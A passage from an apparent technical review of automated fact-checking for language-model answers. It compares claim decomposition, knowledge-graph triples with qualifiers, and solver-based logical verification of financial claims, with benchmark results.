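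The strict rule for combining verdicts may account for much of this difference. On four-fact ChatGPT claims without retrieved passages, six of the eight results for the fixed methods are exactly 0.835. That would happen if the checker rejected every claim and 83.5% of them were false. On the matching Perplexity claims, five of the eight results are exactly 0.392, which suggests the same behaviour on a set where most claims are true. A method that accepted more claims would gain on the Perplexity set and lose on the ChatGPT set, as the learned method did. The results therefore don't show that the learned method found better places to split.

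A model trained to split claims can also split them too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains an extractor partly on the verifier's verdicts. A recurring error was to leave a statement with several parts unsplit, then accept it when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

### Splitting only complicated sentences

ElementCheck, the checker that Wang and colleagues compared with SAFE and others, uses a fixed rule to decide which sentences to examine in parts. A language model lists the people, places, dates and other entities in a sentence and records which pairs the sentence explicitly links. This produces a graph with entities as points and links as lines. The lines have no labels, so the sentence is still needed to tell how two entities are related.

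Under the rule, the verifier checks the sentence as a whole if the graph is connected and its diameter is at most three. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence as context. A graph is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of entities. Its diameter is the number of links on the shortest route between the two entities that are furthest apart.

The claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" would probably give a connected graph of three entities, so the checker would keep it whole rather than separate the prize from the year. "The film opened in Paris, and its composer grew up in Rome" might give two unconnected pairs, film with Paris and composer with Rome, which the checker would then judge separately.

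The checker marks the sentence "refuted" if the evidence refutes any link and "supported" if it supports every link. Otherwise, the checker writes a new claim about the unsettled part of the sentence, with enough context to make sense, and searches again.

This second search accounts for most of the improvement over a simple whole-sentence check. The graph rule mainly reduces how often the checker runs that search. With GPT-4o-mini, adding the rule cut the share of sentences that went through a second search from 58.6% to 21.4%, while balanced accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.3%. With GPT-5.1, the share fell from 74.8% to 29.2% and balanced accuracy barely changed. Ordinary accuracy fell by about one point with GPT-4o-mini and five points with GPT-5.1, because the checker accepted fewer supported sentences.

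The cutoff makes little difference: maximum diameters from two to five gave balanced accuracies between 70.1% and 71.3%. Which sentences are split may not matter much either. In one test, Wang and colleagues sent 37% of sentences to be judged in parts and compared ways of choosing them, without the second search. The graph rule scored 66.1%, while choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random gave scores from 65.1% to 65.7%. Using GPT-5 to choose gave 65.7% and took 2.5 million extra tokens. The graph rule takes little computation once the graph exists, but its advantage of less than one point over random choice is weak evidence that it identifies the sentences that need splitting.

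With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck ran fewer searches than *VERISCORE*'s method and made 26 model calls per answer instead of 45. It used only about 17% fewer tokens, partly because it still has to build the graphs.

These savings didn't come with better verdicts on whether a sentence was supported. Because the checkers don't all judge the same sentences, Wang and colleagues also compared them on 2,468 sentences that they all covered. When the task was to separate supported sentences from all others, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy (73.8%) didn't differ significantly from that of *VERISCORE*'s method (74.4%). When the verifier also had to distinguish "refuted" from "not enough evidence", ElementCheck scored higher, with 57.1% against 51.8%. It would therefore be more useful for correcting an answer than for counting supported sentences.

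### Checking the parts against the whole claim

*The Warrant Gap* studies a more rigid way of splitting. The method divides each claim into the slots who, what, when, where, why and how, then looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each slot the claim uses. The paper calls the passages behind a "supported" verdict the warrant, and examines whether they entail the claim.

The researchers tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. Filling slots was less accurate than judging claims whole in ten of the twelve combinations. The largest drop was on FEVER, where Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. FEVER's claims are short and usually need only one passage. A short claim doesn't contain much to put in the slots, and a fragment such as a place or a time carries little information by itself.

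Their repair, called SIFT, keeps the slots but adds a step. After combining the slot verdicts, the model looks again for a passage that supports or contradicts the full claim, and changes the verdict if the passage disagrees with it. Consider the false claim that Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1911, and an article that covers both her prizes. The article has a match for who, what and when, so filling slots alone would probably support the claim. The extra step checks the full claim, so a passage dating the physics prize to 1903 should lead the model to reject it.

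SIFT recovered 53.2% of the accuracy that slot-filling had lost across those ten combinations. For Gemma 2 on FEVER, it raised accuracy to 78.7%, still ten points lower than when the claims were judged whole. It did better than whole-claim judging in only two of the ten combinations.

The paper also tests ordinary atomic splitting, which produces as many facts as the claim contains. At worst, it scored 7.4 points below whole-claim judging, and it scored higher in six of the twelve combinations. On FEVER, Gemma 2 rose from 88.7% to 93.3%. The paper concludes that the fixed slots cause the damage, not splitting itself. But splitting cannot explain all of the gains, because most FEVER claims already contain about one fact and atomic splitting leaves them nearly unchanged. The improvement there may come from differences in the prompts.

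Accuracy doesn't show whether a model cited good evidence, so the researchers used a separate entailment model to measure the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim. On a dataset called DP, where each claim comes with several retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 judged 67.4% of claims correctly when it read them whole, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts passed this test. With atomic splitting, accuracy fell to 60.0% and the share that passed rose to 64.7%. Atomic splitting raised that share in all twelve combinations. A reader who wants to inspect the evidence may accept somewhat lower accuracy for better citations.

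Adding the full-claim check to atomic splitting raised accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations but lowered the share of well-supported verdicts in eleven. The check made the models more likely to accept claims, including some that the cited passage didn't adequately support. It corrects errors caused by losing context in splitting, but when no context was lost, it mostly makes the standard more lenient.

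SIFT helped a larger model, Qwen3-14B, when the evidence was spread over several documents. On DP, the model's accuracy was 67.5% with SIFT and 56.0% when it judged claims whole. On 5PILS, which also has several documents per claim, the figures were 79.2% and 70.7%. On FEVER, accuracy was one point lower with SIFT. The three smaller models did not gain consistently on DP and 5PILS, so the number of documents can't be the only factor.

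### Conditions for splitting

When a checker already has the relevant document and the claim is short, the best default is to judge the claim whole. Strong verifiers miss few errors here, so splitting usually does more harm by rejecting true claims than good by catching extra errors. Splitting is easier to justify when a claim combines facts from different documents, because the checker may need a separate search for each. ElementCheck's second search and Qwen3-14B's results on DP and 5PILS suggest this, but neither separates the effect of splitting from that of extra searching or checking.

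Splitting a claim also requires evidence specific to each part and a verifier that rarely rejects true parts. In Akhter and colleagues' tests, listing the parts alongside the same set of documents gave no reliable benefit and sometimes made results worse. Matching evidence to each part is not enough if the verdicts on the parts are poor. The verifier should also see the original sentence, because a part can lose information that is in the full sentence.

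A checker that has to show where an answer is wrong needs smaller claims, even if they don't improve the overall verdict. But splitting a true sentence gives the verifier several chances to reject part of it by mistake. The checker can reduce this risk by judging each sentence whole first and splitting only those that fail or remain unsettled, although it will then miss any error in a sentence that wrongly passes. To decide whether that is acceptable, the people running the checker can label a sample of their own claims and measure how often the verifier rejects true parts and how often it misses errors in whole claims. They can't take these rates from published averages, because the rates vary with the verifier, the evidence and the kind of claim.

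## Representing claims as knowledge-graph triples

Most of the checkers described so far write each claim as a sentence. A triple instead splits the claim into three parts, as in (AIDAstella, built by, Meyer Werft), which means that the German shipyard Meyer Werft built the cruise ship AIDAstella. ElementCheck's graph shows only that two entities are linked, whereas a triple also names the relation between them.

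### What a triple fixes

Writing a triple means deciding what is related to what, and in which direction. The earlier sentence about AI advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B leaves open whether both companies made progress in both fields. A set of triples either includes (AI, advanced renewable energy at, Company B) or leaves it out, so the extractor has to pick a reading.

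Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph edited by volunteers, gives each entity its own identifier and each relation a definition. Once a checker has found the right entry for Stephen Miller, it can't confuse him with an architect called John Miller. Triples that a language model extracts from text have no such shared vocabulary, so "built by" and "constructed by" are different relations until a person or program matches them.

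A checker can express claims as triples and judge them against ordinary text. It can also use a reference graph such as Wikidata as the evidence. These uses have different weaknesses, and doing well at one does not reliably predict doing well at the other.

### Checking triples against text

RefChecker and GraphEval, both from 2024, represent claims as triples. A language model turns the answer into triples, and a verifier compares each one with a reference text. GraphEval's verifier is a model trained to judge entailment, according to *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026). GraphCheck (2025) builds graphs from both the claim and the source document. A neural network then encodes the graphs as extra input for the language model that gives the verdict.

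*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) lists GraphEval's results on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Adding triples raised the balanced accuracy of three entailment models from 66.0% to 71.5%, from 61.3% to 72.4% and from 74.9% to 79.2%. The gain may come from splitting the summaries rather than from the triple format.

A small test in Agrawal's *Graphing the Truth* (2025) suggests that splitting the summary explains much of GraphEval's performance. Judging summaries sentence by sentence, with pronouns resolved and one neighbouring sentence on each side for context, scored 70%, close to GraphEval's 71.5%. Agrawal also extracted triples from both the article and the summary and compared the two sets. This scored only 53%, barely above chance, and took about eight hours instead of 30 minutes. The program counted every failed extraction as a hallucination,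 which probably explains part of the poor result. KEA Explain also extracts triples from both texts and reached 76.1% on SummEval, but Haskins and Adams chose its decision threshold to maximise balanced accuracy on that benchmark.

A triple can also be malformed even when the text contains the intended fact. A lenient verifier might pass (Nobel Prize in Physics, won, Marie Curie) because the intended fact is clear, although the subject and object are swapped. *GraphMERT* (2025), which describes a method for building graphs from text, therefore has the verifier check both that the text supports each triple and that the triple makes logical sense.

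### How qualifiers repair a triple

*TriQua* uses the sentence about France's population to show what plain triples lose. In the paper's example, RefChecker turns it into three triples:

- (France, has population of, 64.5 million)
- (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026)
- (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments)

The first triple omits both the year and the exclusion, so it is misleading in the same way as the shorter sentences about France discussed earlier. The other two keep this context, but their subject is a phrase containing the population figure rather than France, and a reference graph is unlikely to have a node for that phrase.

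TriQua keeps the first triple as a base and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. In general, a claim has the form

((subject, relation, object), {(q<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>1</sub>), …, (q<sub>m</sub>, v<sub>m</sub>)})

where each q is a label, such as "time", and each v is its value, such as "2026". A simple claim like "France is located in Europe" has no qualifiers.

The verifier judges the base triple and its qualifiers together, then lists every part that failed. For the false claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911, it would receive (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) with the qualifier (time, 1911). Given evidence that she won the physics prize in 1903, it should reject the claim and mark only the year as wrong.

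TriQua follows Wikidata's rule that a qualifier can modify only the base triple, not another qualifier. In "Apple announced a product line, according to a press release published on Monday", the press release can be a qualifier on the announcement, but Monday dates the press release, so the publication date needs its own triple. Unrelated facts also need their own triples, so Curie's birthplace doesn't belong on the triple about her prize.

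### How well the triples preserve meaning

The TriQua researchers extracted claims from ChatGPT biographies and from the 200 answers on broader subjects mentioned earlier, which come from the LongFact dataset. Two language models then judged whether the source entailed each claim and whether the claim could stand alone. The table gives the verdicts of one judge, Qwen3.5-397B.

| Extractor | Form of claim | Entailed, biographies | Entailed, LongFact | Stands alone, biographies | Stands alone, LongFact |
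|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Plain triples | 99.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 91.3% |
| *VERISCORE* | Sentences | 99.6% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | Triples with qualifiers | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 95.4% |

The form of a claim hardly matters for biographies, but on LongFact about one in 14 plain triples failed the entailment test, compared with about one in 70 of TriQua's claims. The second judge, GLM-5, was stricter but ranked the three methods in the same order on LongFact. VERISCORE's sentences were the most self-contained, although the researchers noticed that they sometimes included details that weren't in the source.

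The entailment test probably understates what plain triples lose. The judge is instructed to accept a claim that drops a date or place if the core action is unchanged. For example, "Alice played for Team B" passes even when the source includes "in 2008". So the 99.5% result for biographies doesn't show that plain triples keep dates, which are among the main things qualifiers record.

The results also call for caution because Qwen3.5-397B, one of the two judges, had extracted the claims it was judging. The judges' agreement on individual claims was often only moderate, partly because so few claims failed. The paper's comparison with human judgements of factuality uses only biographies, which suit triples because they are mostly about people, places and dates. Checking every qualifier can also make the verifier too strict, as it did on the short claims in CLEARFACTS.

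The extractor rarely misused qualifiers. About 40% of its claims had at least one, and the judges found a harmful mistake in 1% to 2% of those. But the format may add little for abstract text. One example in TriQua's prompt is a triple about attachment theory, a psychological theory of infants' bonds with their carers. The triple's object is a 21-word clause about how that bond affects a person's emotional development, so one of the three slots contains most of a sentence.

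### Looking up a claim in a reference graph

When a graph is the evidence, the checker has to match the claim's wording to the graph's entries. Early methods avoided this problem. According to *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), they took one triple at a time, assumed that its entities were already in the graph, and scored the paths between them. One such method gave less weight to paths through very general entities such as "France", since two people may both be linked to it but be otherwise unrelated. These methods can't take a chatbot's paragraph as input.

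A checker for free text starts with entity linking, matching each name to an entry in the graph. Haskins and Adams used an automatic linker to find Wikidata entries and then retrieved the triples that connect them. They tested this on 238 passages that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote in the style of Wikipedia biographies. Their checker caught a larger share of the false sentences than the two methods they compared it with, but also raised more false alarms. They suspect the checker couldn't retrieve obscure entities from Wikidata.

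Next, the checker has to match the claim's relation to one in the graph. *DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Aaron Boogaard was from Canada where one of the languages spoken is French". DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, has no relation called "from". An earlier system, PGR, had GPT-4o write a small program to query the graph, but the program failed on this word and PGR returned "false" for a claim labelled true.

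DARE avoids inventing relations by first retrieving every triple attached to the entities in the claim. A language model picks the relevant ones, argues both for and against the claim, and scores each argument between 0 and 1. If the scores differ by less than 0.5, the system adds the entities it has just found and searches again, for up to five rounds. For the Boogaard claim, it found in the first round that he was born in Canada, and the scores were 0.55 for and 0.45 against. In the second, it found that French is a language of Canada, and the scores became 0.95 for and 0.10 against. This reading of the claim is sensible, but people can be from a country where they weren't born.

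Converting triples into sentences can also change a relation. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (Cui, 2026) describes a system that writes a sentence for each triple to help a classifier judge it. Given a triple recording that MC Hammer was nominated for a Grammy, the system wrote that he had "earned" one. The classifier still gave the right label, so the mistake doesn't show up in the accuracy figures.

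**Path search** is necessary when no single triple settles the claim. To check "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg", the checker must find a company x for which the graph contains both (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, x) and (x, location, Papenburg). Here x is Meyer Werft. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths to examine. In *LogosKG*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed a standard graph library on medical data. It took 0.2 milliseconds for one step, 5 for two, 94 for three and 622 for four.

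Finally, a checker can test whether a claim is consistent with the graph's ontology, a set of rules about types of entity and the relations they can have. The rules may require, for example, that the object of "born in" is a place, which rules out (Obama, born in, banana). Kekatos and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers also compare claims with a web of sources they already accept, so consistency checks suit the task. But a consistent claim can be false. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" passes any type check because Jeddah is a city.

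### Results on FactKG

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built FactKG, the main benchmark for this kind of checking, from DBpedia. It has about 108,000 claims of five types. The table gives an example of each type and the accuracy that Li and colleagues report for four systems. BERT, an older language model, was given only the claim. The 2023 baseline is Kim and colleagues' system, which predicts the relations and the number of steps and then searches for a matching path.

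| Type of claim | Example | BERT, no evidence | 2023 baseline | PGR with GPT-4o | DARE with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. | 69.6% | 83.2% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Conjunction | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. | 63.3% | 77.7% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Existence | Meyer Werft had a parent company. | 61.8% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
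| Multi-hop | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. | 70.1% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| Negation | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg. | 63.6% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| All | | 65.2% | 77.7% | 86.8% | 88.1% |

Evidence from the graph helps overall, but multi-hop claims remain difficult. On these, the 2023 baseline did slightly worse than BERT did without evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that the search often retrieved the wrong paths and that these misled the verifier.

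Accuracy also depends on how the model weighs the evidence. When DARE argued only one side of each claim, its accuracy fell to 63.2%, below BERT's, because the model tended to overestimate support. Sawczyn and colleagues found a related problem when they asked a language model to answer questions by choosing entities from part of a graph. On three test sets, 46% to 63% of its responses were wrong. Some correct answers were missing from that part of the graph, but a model can also answer from memory without using the graph.

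Checking FactKG's claims is easier than checking a chatbot's answer. Its true claims come from triples already in DBpedia, so the evidence is always there, and each claim comes with a list of its entities, so the checker can skip entity linking. To make many of the false claims, Kim and colleagues swapped in an entity of the same type that was more than four links away from everything in the original. A chatbot's errors are often closer to the truth. It might, for instance, confuse Jeddah with Riyadh, which are both directly linked to Saudi Arabia. BERT also scored 65.2% without evidence, compared with 51.4% for always choosing the more common label, which suggests that it could classify some claims using memorised facts or the claims' wording.

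### Combining a graph with text

A checker can combine a graph with ordinary text. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, an agent that plans a check and then chooses among five tools. Three search the graph for definitions, neighbouring triples and paths of up to three steps. The other two search Wikipedia and the web.

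The researchers tested SHARP on triples from two graphs, Freebase and Wikidata. They made half the triples false by swapping in another entity of the same type. They also removed each triple under test from the graph results, so the agent couldn't simply look it up.

| Tools available | Accuracy, Freebase triples | Accuracy, Wikidata triples |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and text | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Text only | 78.4% | 83.7% |
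| Graph only | 75.7% | 80.5% |

Each source evidently supplies something the other lacks. But the input already used the graph's vocabulary, so these figures don't include errors from extracting triples, linking entities or matching relations. In a hand-checked sample of 100 correct verdicts, 15 had insufficient evidence.

### When a fact is missing from the graph

If a search of the graph finds nothing, the claim may be false or the graph may be incomplete. A system that makes the closed-world assumption treats every missing fact as false. This is reasonable for an airline's list of its own flights, which is meant to be complete. Wikidata and DBpedia aren't complete, so a checker should make the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, and return "not enough evidence". FactKG has no such label, so a system can do well on it by treating a missing path as a refutation.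 Outside the benchmark, the same rule would reject many true claims about people and events that the graph doesn't cover.

A fact that differs from a claim does not necessarily refute it. To explain a verdict, KEA Explain looks for pairs of triples that match in two slots and differ clearly in the third, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome). This works for France because it has only one capital, but the rule would find false contradictions where several answers are correct. South Africa has three capitals, and Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry.

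A checker can safely refute a claim if the relation allows only one value, as with a person's date of birth, and the graph has a different one. It can also refute a claim if the graph is known to be complete for the facts in question. For example, Wilhelm Wien alone won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a full list of laureates refutes the claim that Marie Curie won it that year. Her 1903 physics prize alone does not refute the claim, because a person can win more than once.

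Knowledge graphs often have gaps in coverage. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a graph of 38 million triples extracted from a language model. Researchers checked a sample against the web and could verify the large majority of the entities that Wikidata lacked. Building graphs automatically can fill such gaps, but it also adds errors. Although more than 90% of the sampled triples were accurate, the full graph could still contain many false ones, so a graph built this way needs fact-checking before it can serve as evidence. *AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to unreliable sources and faulty extraction, and describes a system that checks a graph's triples against documents.

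Entries also go out of date. FactKG uses DBpedia as it was in October 2015, when Elizabeth II was still queen of Canada. Ma and colleagues found that labels in their older benchmarks sometimes conflict with current Wikidata entries or web pages. Start and end dates, attached as qualifiers, let a checker distinguish a former office-holder from the current one, but only if someone keeps them up to date.

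Some claims, even simple ones, use a relation that the graph doesn't include. For "Patients in Scotland pay a charge for each prescription", the graph is likely to have entries for Scotland and prescriptions, but it may have no relation for who pays for medicines. In that case, the checker has nothing to look up and would do better to search the web.

### Which claims suit triples

Triples work best for stable relations between named things, such as who wrote a book, where a company has its headquarters or which team a player joined. Triples with qualifiers also suit awards, terms of office and dated statistics. Reference graphs usually contain these kinds of facts, and one or two triples are often enough to check them.

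Comparisons are harder. "This book includes more code examples" is incomplete without the other book, so TriQua prompts the extractor to find that book in the context and attach it as a "compared to" qualifier. A reference graph seldom contains the comparison itself, so the checker has to look up both items and compare them.

A qualifier can keep a causal link that splitting the claim would lose. The earlier example about a database crash could become (website, went offline), with the crash as a qualifier giving the cause. But the time, 09:18 UTC, belongs to the crash, and a qualifier can't have its own qualifier, so the time has to stay as text inside the qualifier's value or go into a separate triple about the crash. A public graph is unlikely to cover either event, so the evidence would have to be text.

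For reported opinions and estimates, TriQua makes the source the subject, the reporting verb the relation and the reported claim the object. A verdict on "Critics described the film as thrilling" then covers only whether critics described it that way. Similarly, if a report estimates that a policy created 10,000 jobs, the checker can confirm that the report contains the estimate without checking whether it is right. Checking the estimate itself requires a second claim, which is embedded in the object of the first.

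Negation is awkward to represent because graphs mostly record what is true. TriQua keeps "not" inside the relation, which works when the evidence is text. When the evidence is a reference graph, the checker has to infer the negative from a conflicting fact or a missing one, and a missing fact proves nothing unless the graph is complete. Li and colleagues attribute PGR's weaker results on negation to the way it turns "not" into a search for a missing link. Negated claims can also be ambiguous. "AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg" could deny the builder, the place or the combination, and the extractor has to choose one reading before the checker can look anything up.

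## Translating claims into formal logic

First-order logic can give each reading of an ambiguous negation its own formula. If "AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg" denies only the combination of builder and place, the formula is

¬(BuiltBy(AIDAstella, MeyerWerft) ∧ BuiltIn(AIDAstella, Papenburg))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". If the sentence accepts the builder and denies the place, the formula is

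BuiltBy(AIDAstella, MeyerWerft) ∧ ¬BuiltIn(AIDAstella, Papenburg)

A program can test either formula without guessing what "not" applies to, but a person or a model still has to choose between them. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic, involves many such choices.

### What logic adds to triples

BuiltBy(AIDAstella, MeyerWerft) contains the same information as a plain triple. Logic can also combine such statements and generalise over them. In the table, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and → means "if … then". The variables stand for people in England in the first row and for parts of the UK in the fourth.

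| Word | Claim | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | All children in England get free prescriptions. | ∀x (Child(x) → Free(x)) |
| If | If Ann is a child, she gets free prescriptions. | Child(Ann) → Free(Ann) |
| Not | Ann does not get free prescriptions. | ¬Free(Ann) |
| At least three | At least three parts of the UK have free prescriptions for everyone. | ∃x ∃y ∃z (FreeForAll(x) ∧ FreeForAll(y) ∧ FreeForAll(z) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ x ≠ z ∧ y ≠ z) |
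| More than | Apple's expenses were higher in 2025 than in 2024. | Expenses(Apple, 2025) > Expenses(Apple, 2024) |

The fourth formula needs the three ≠ conditions because without them x, y and z could all be Scotland, and that one example would make the formula true. A knowledge graph can list Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland separately, but checking the claim still requires counting them. Kekatos and colleagues describe a dataset that pairs 43,821 claims about a graph with formulas that support counting and comparison, along with a program that runs the formulas.

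### Testing a numerical claim

Take the claim "Apple's total operating expenses rose by more than $5 billion in fiscal 2025". Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, reproduce the relevant accounts. In millions of dollars, Apple spent 34,550 on research and development and 27,601 on selling, general and administrative costs in 2025, and its total for 2024 was 57,467. Call these r, s and p, and call the 2025 total t. The evidence and the claim then become

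Evidence: r = 34,550 ∧ s = 27,601 ∧ t = r + s ∧ p = 57,467

Claim: t − p > 5,000

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas, which can include arithmetic, all true at once. The formulas are satisfiable if such values exist and unsatisfiable if the solver proves that none do.

To reach a verdict, the checker runs the solver twice, once on the evidence with the claim and once on the evidence with the claim's negation. Here the evidence fixes t at 62,151, a rise of 4,684, so the evidence and the claim can't both be true and the verdict is "refuted". If the claim had been "more than $4 billion", the evidence would have contradicted its negation, and the verdict would have been "supported". If the 2024 total were missing, p could take any value, so the solver could satisfy the constraints in both runs and the verdict would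 be "not enough evidence".

The checker should also test whether the evidence is consistent by itself. Contradictory evidence is unsatisfiable with any claim and also with its negation, so it would both support and refute every claim. A solver can often identify the conflict. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of five reports of one incident with inconsistent casualty counts and timings, where a solver could find the two reports that can't both be right.

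### Solvers, programs and natural logic

The most direct approach is to translate both the evidence and the claim into formal logic and give them to a solver. Logic-LM (2023) does this for reasoning problems and passes the solver's error messages back to the language model so it can correct its formulas. Kekatos and colleagues report that Logic-LM scored 39.2 points higher than ordinary prompting and 18.4 points higher than step-by-step prompting. Today's models reason much better unaided, so the gain would probably be smaller now.

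ProgramFC uses logic only to organise the check. A language model writes a short program for a complex claim, and each step of the program calls a tool that does one small task. For "The founder of Acme was born in France", the program might first find the founder's name, Mira, and then check "Mira was born in France". Unlike a plain list of smaller claims, the program passes results from one step to the next and specifies how to combine them. Readers can see which step failed. But a model may still carry out the individual steps, so a correctly structured program can return a wrong verdict.

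**Natural logic** works on the sentence's own words instead of translating them. It replaces one phrase at a time and tracks how each replacement affects the meaning. "She was born in London" entails "She was born in England" because England includes London. The word "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so "She was not born in England" entails "She was not born in London".

ProoFVer applies natural logic to fact-checking. It replaces parts of a claim with parts of the evidence in a series of steps, labels each replacement with a relation such as "equivalent" or "incompatible", and computes the verdict from the labels by fixed rules. For the claim that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, replacing "Jeddah" with "Riyadh" should get the label "incompatible", which leads to the verdict "refuted". The verdict depends only on the steps shown, whereas an explanation that a model writes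 afterwards may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. According to Kekatos and colleagues, ProoFVer beat the next best system by 13.2 points on counterfactual cases, which have deliberately altered facts.

However, a wrong label still produces a wrong verdict, and swapping phrases can't do arithmetic, such as adding up Apple's expenses. Kekatos and colleagues argue that claims that involve counting, totalling or comparing need a program to do the calculation.

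### Checking financial answers against company filings

Hall and colleagues' VeriFin system checks numerical answers to questions about US companies' accounts. Companies file these accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with what it measures, its period and its unit. The filings also record how figures add up to subtotals. VeriFin therefore doesn't need to translate free text into arbitrary formulas.

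In VeriFin, a language model reads the question and the filing and proposes which figures and which calculation the answer requires, without using the answer being checked. Ordinary code then looks up the figures in the filed data. The calculation must come from the question, the filing, or a registry of documented financial definitions. If VeriFin can't find a required figure or a calculation from one of these sources, it abstains.

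Otherwise, it gives the solver Z3 a formula of the form

(x<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ x<sub>n</sub> = m<sub>n</sub>) ∧ (e = f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)) ∧ (|e − v| ≤ τ)

where each m is a filed figure, f is the calculation, e is the expected answer, v is the answer under test and τ is the allowance for rounding. For Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, e is 62,151 and τ is 0.5, both in millions. An answer of 62,151 passes, while 57,467, the previous year's total, fails.

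Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 600 questions about filings by 28 companies. Of these answers, 92 were wrong. VeriFin accepted none of them, while the four methods compared with it accepted between 6 and all 92. Of the 508 correct answers, VeriFin accepted 455, rejected 46 and abstained on seven. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

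The advantage nearly disappeared on answers from GPT-5.5, which got only three of the 600 questions wrong. The judge accepted one of those three, and two other methods accepted none. The benchmark also suits VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin can take its formulas from the same declarations. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an existing benchmark, VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers but abstained on 18% to 51% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the answers.

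In two of the wrong rejections, the solver worked correctly but had been given the wrong problem. In one, VeriFin checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. In the other, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and made an unnecessary adjustment for depreciation.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the 600 questions, but recalculated the results directly instead of using a solver. Its checker accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the filed figures and declared calculations, since adding up a few known numbers hardly requires a solver. On two benchmarks where the checker had only a passage and a table to work from, 89.0% and 92.1% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 85.2% and 93.1% for a language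 model judge.

Guan and colleagues also had a model classify 190 wrong answers by AI agents to financial questions. Only two were errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. In 145 cases, the evidence was missing, wrong or didn't support the answer, and in 32 the agent used a wrong definition, method or interpretation. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but the imbalance is too large for a few mistakes to explain. One agent calculated the share of Caterpillar's revenue from its Resource Industries segment as 19.1%. A solver would have confirmed the division, but the agent had divided by the company's total revenue instead of the total for reportable segments, which gives 17.5%.

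### A valid proof of a different claim

Kekatos and colleagues identify mistranslation as the main danger of this approach. A solver's guarantee covers only the formula it receives, so if that formula misstates the original sentence, the solver may produce what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". This is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake because the proof itself is valid.

Consider the claim "Only children get free prescriptions in England". It means that anyone who gets free prescriptions is a child:

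∀x (Free(x) → Child(x))

The claim "only children get free prescriptions" is false, since people aged 60 and over also get them. Its correct translation is ∀x (Free(x) → Child(x)). A translator that reverses the arrow produces ∀x (Child(x) → Free(x)), which means that all children get free prescriptions. That is true, so a solver with the right evidence would prove it, and the checker would label the false claim "supported".

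As with triples, a claim and its evidence can also fail to match because they use different vocabularies. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three acceptable formulas for "Every student passed some exam". One relates students to exams:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

Another replaces everything after the arrow with the single property PassedSomeExam(x), and the third adds a sufficient grade. The solver treats these names as arbitrary symbols. If the evidence uses Passed, the claim uses PassedSomeExam, and no other formula links them, the solver will return "not enough evidence" for a claim that the evidence plainly supports.

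Brunello and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the vocabulary, with a stated meaning for each symbol, before comparing translations. That is feasible for company accounts or traffic law, but a chatbot's answer can be about anything, so the checker would have to create a suitable vocabulary for each answer.

A wrong translation can still produce the right verdict. Brunello and colleagues point out that incorrect formulas can have the same entailment relation as the original sentences. For example, if a translator reversed the implication arrow in the formulas for both the claim and a matching sentence in the evidence, the solver would still find that they agree.

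### Assumptions that the text leaves out

Even an accurate translation may not produce the expected verdict, because people fill gaps in a text without noticing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits* using ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement and a label of "entailment" (supported), "contradiction" (refuted) or "neutral" (not enough evidence).

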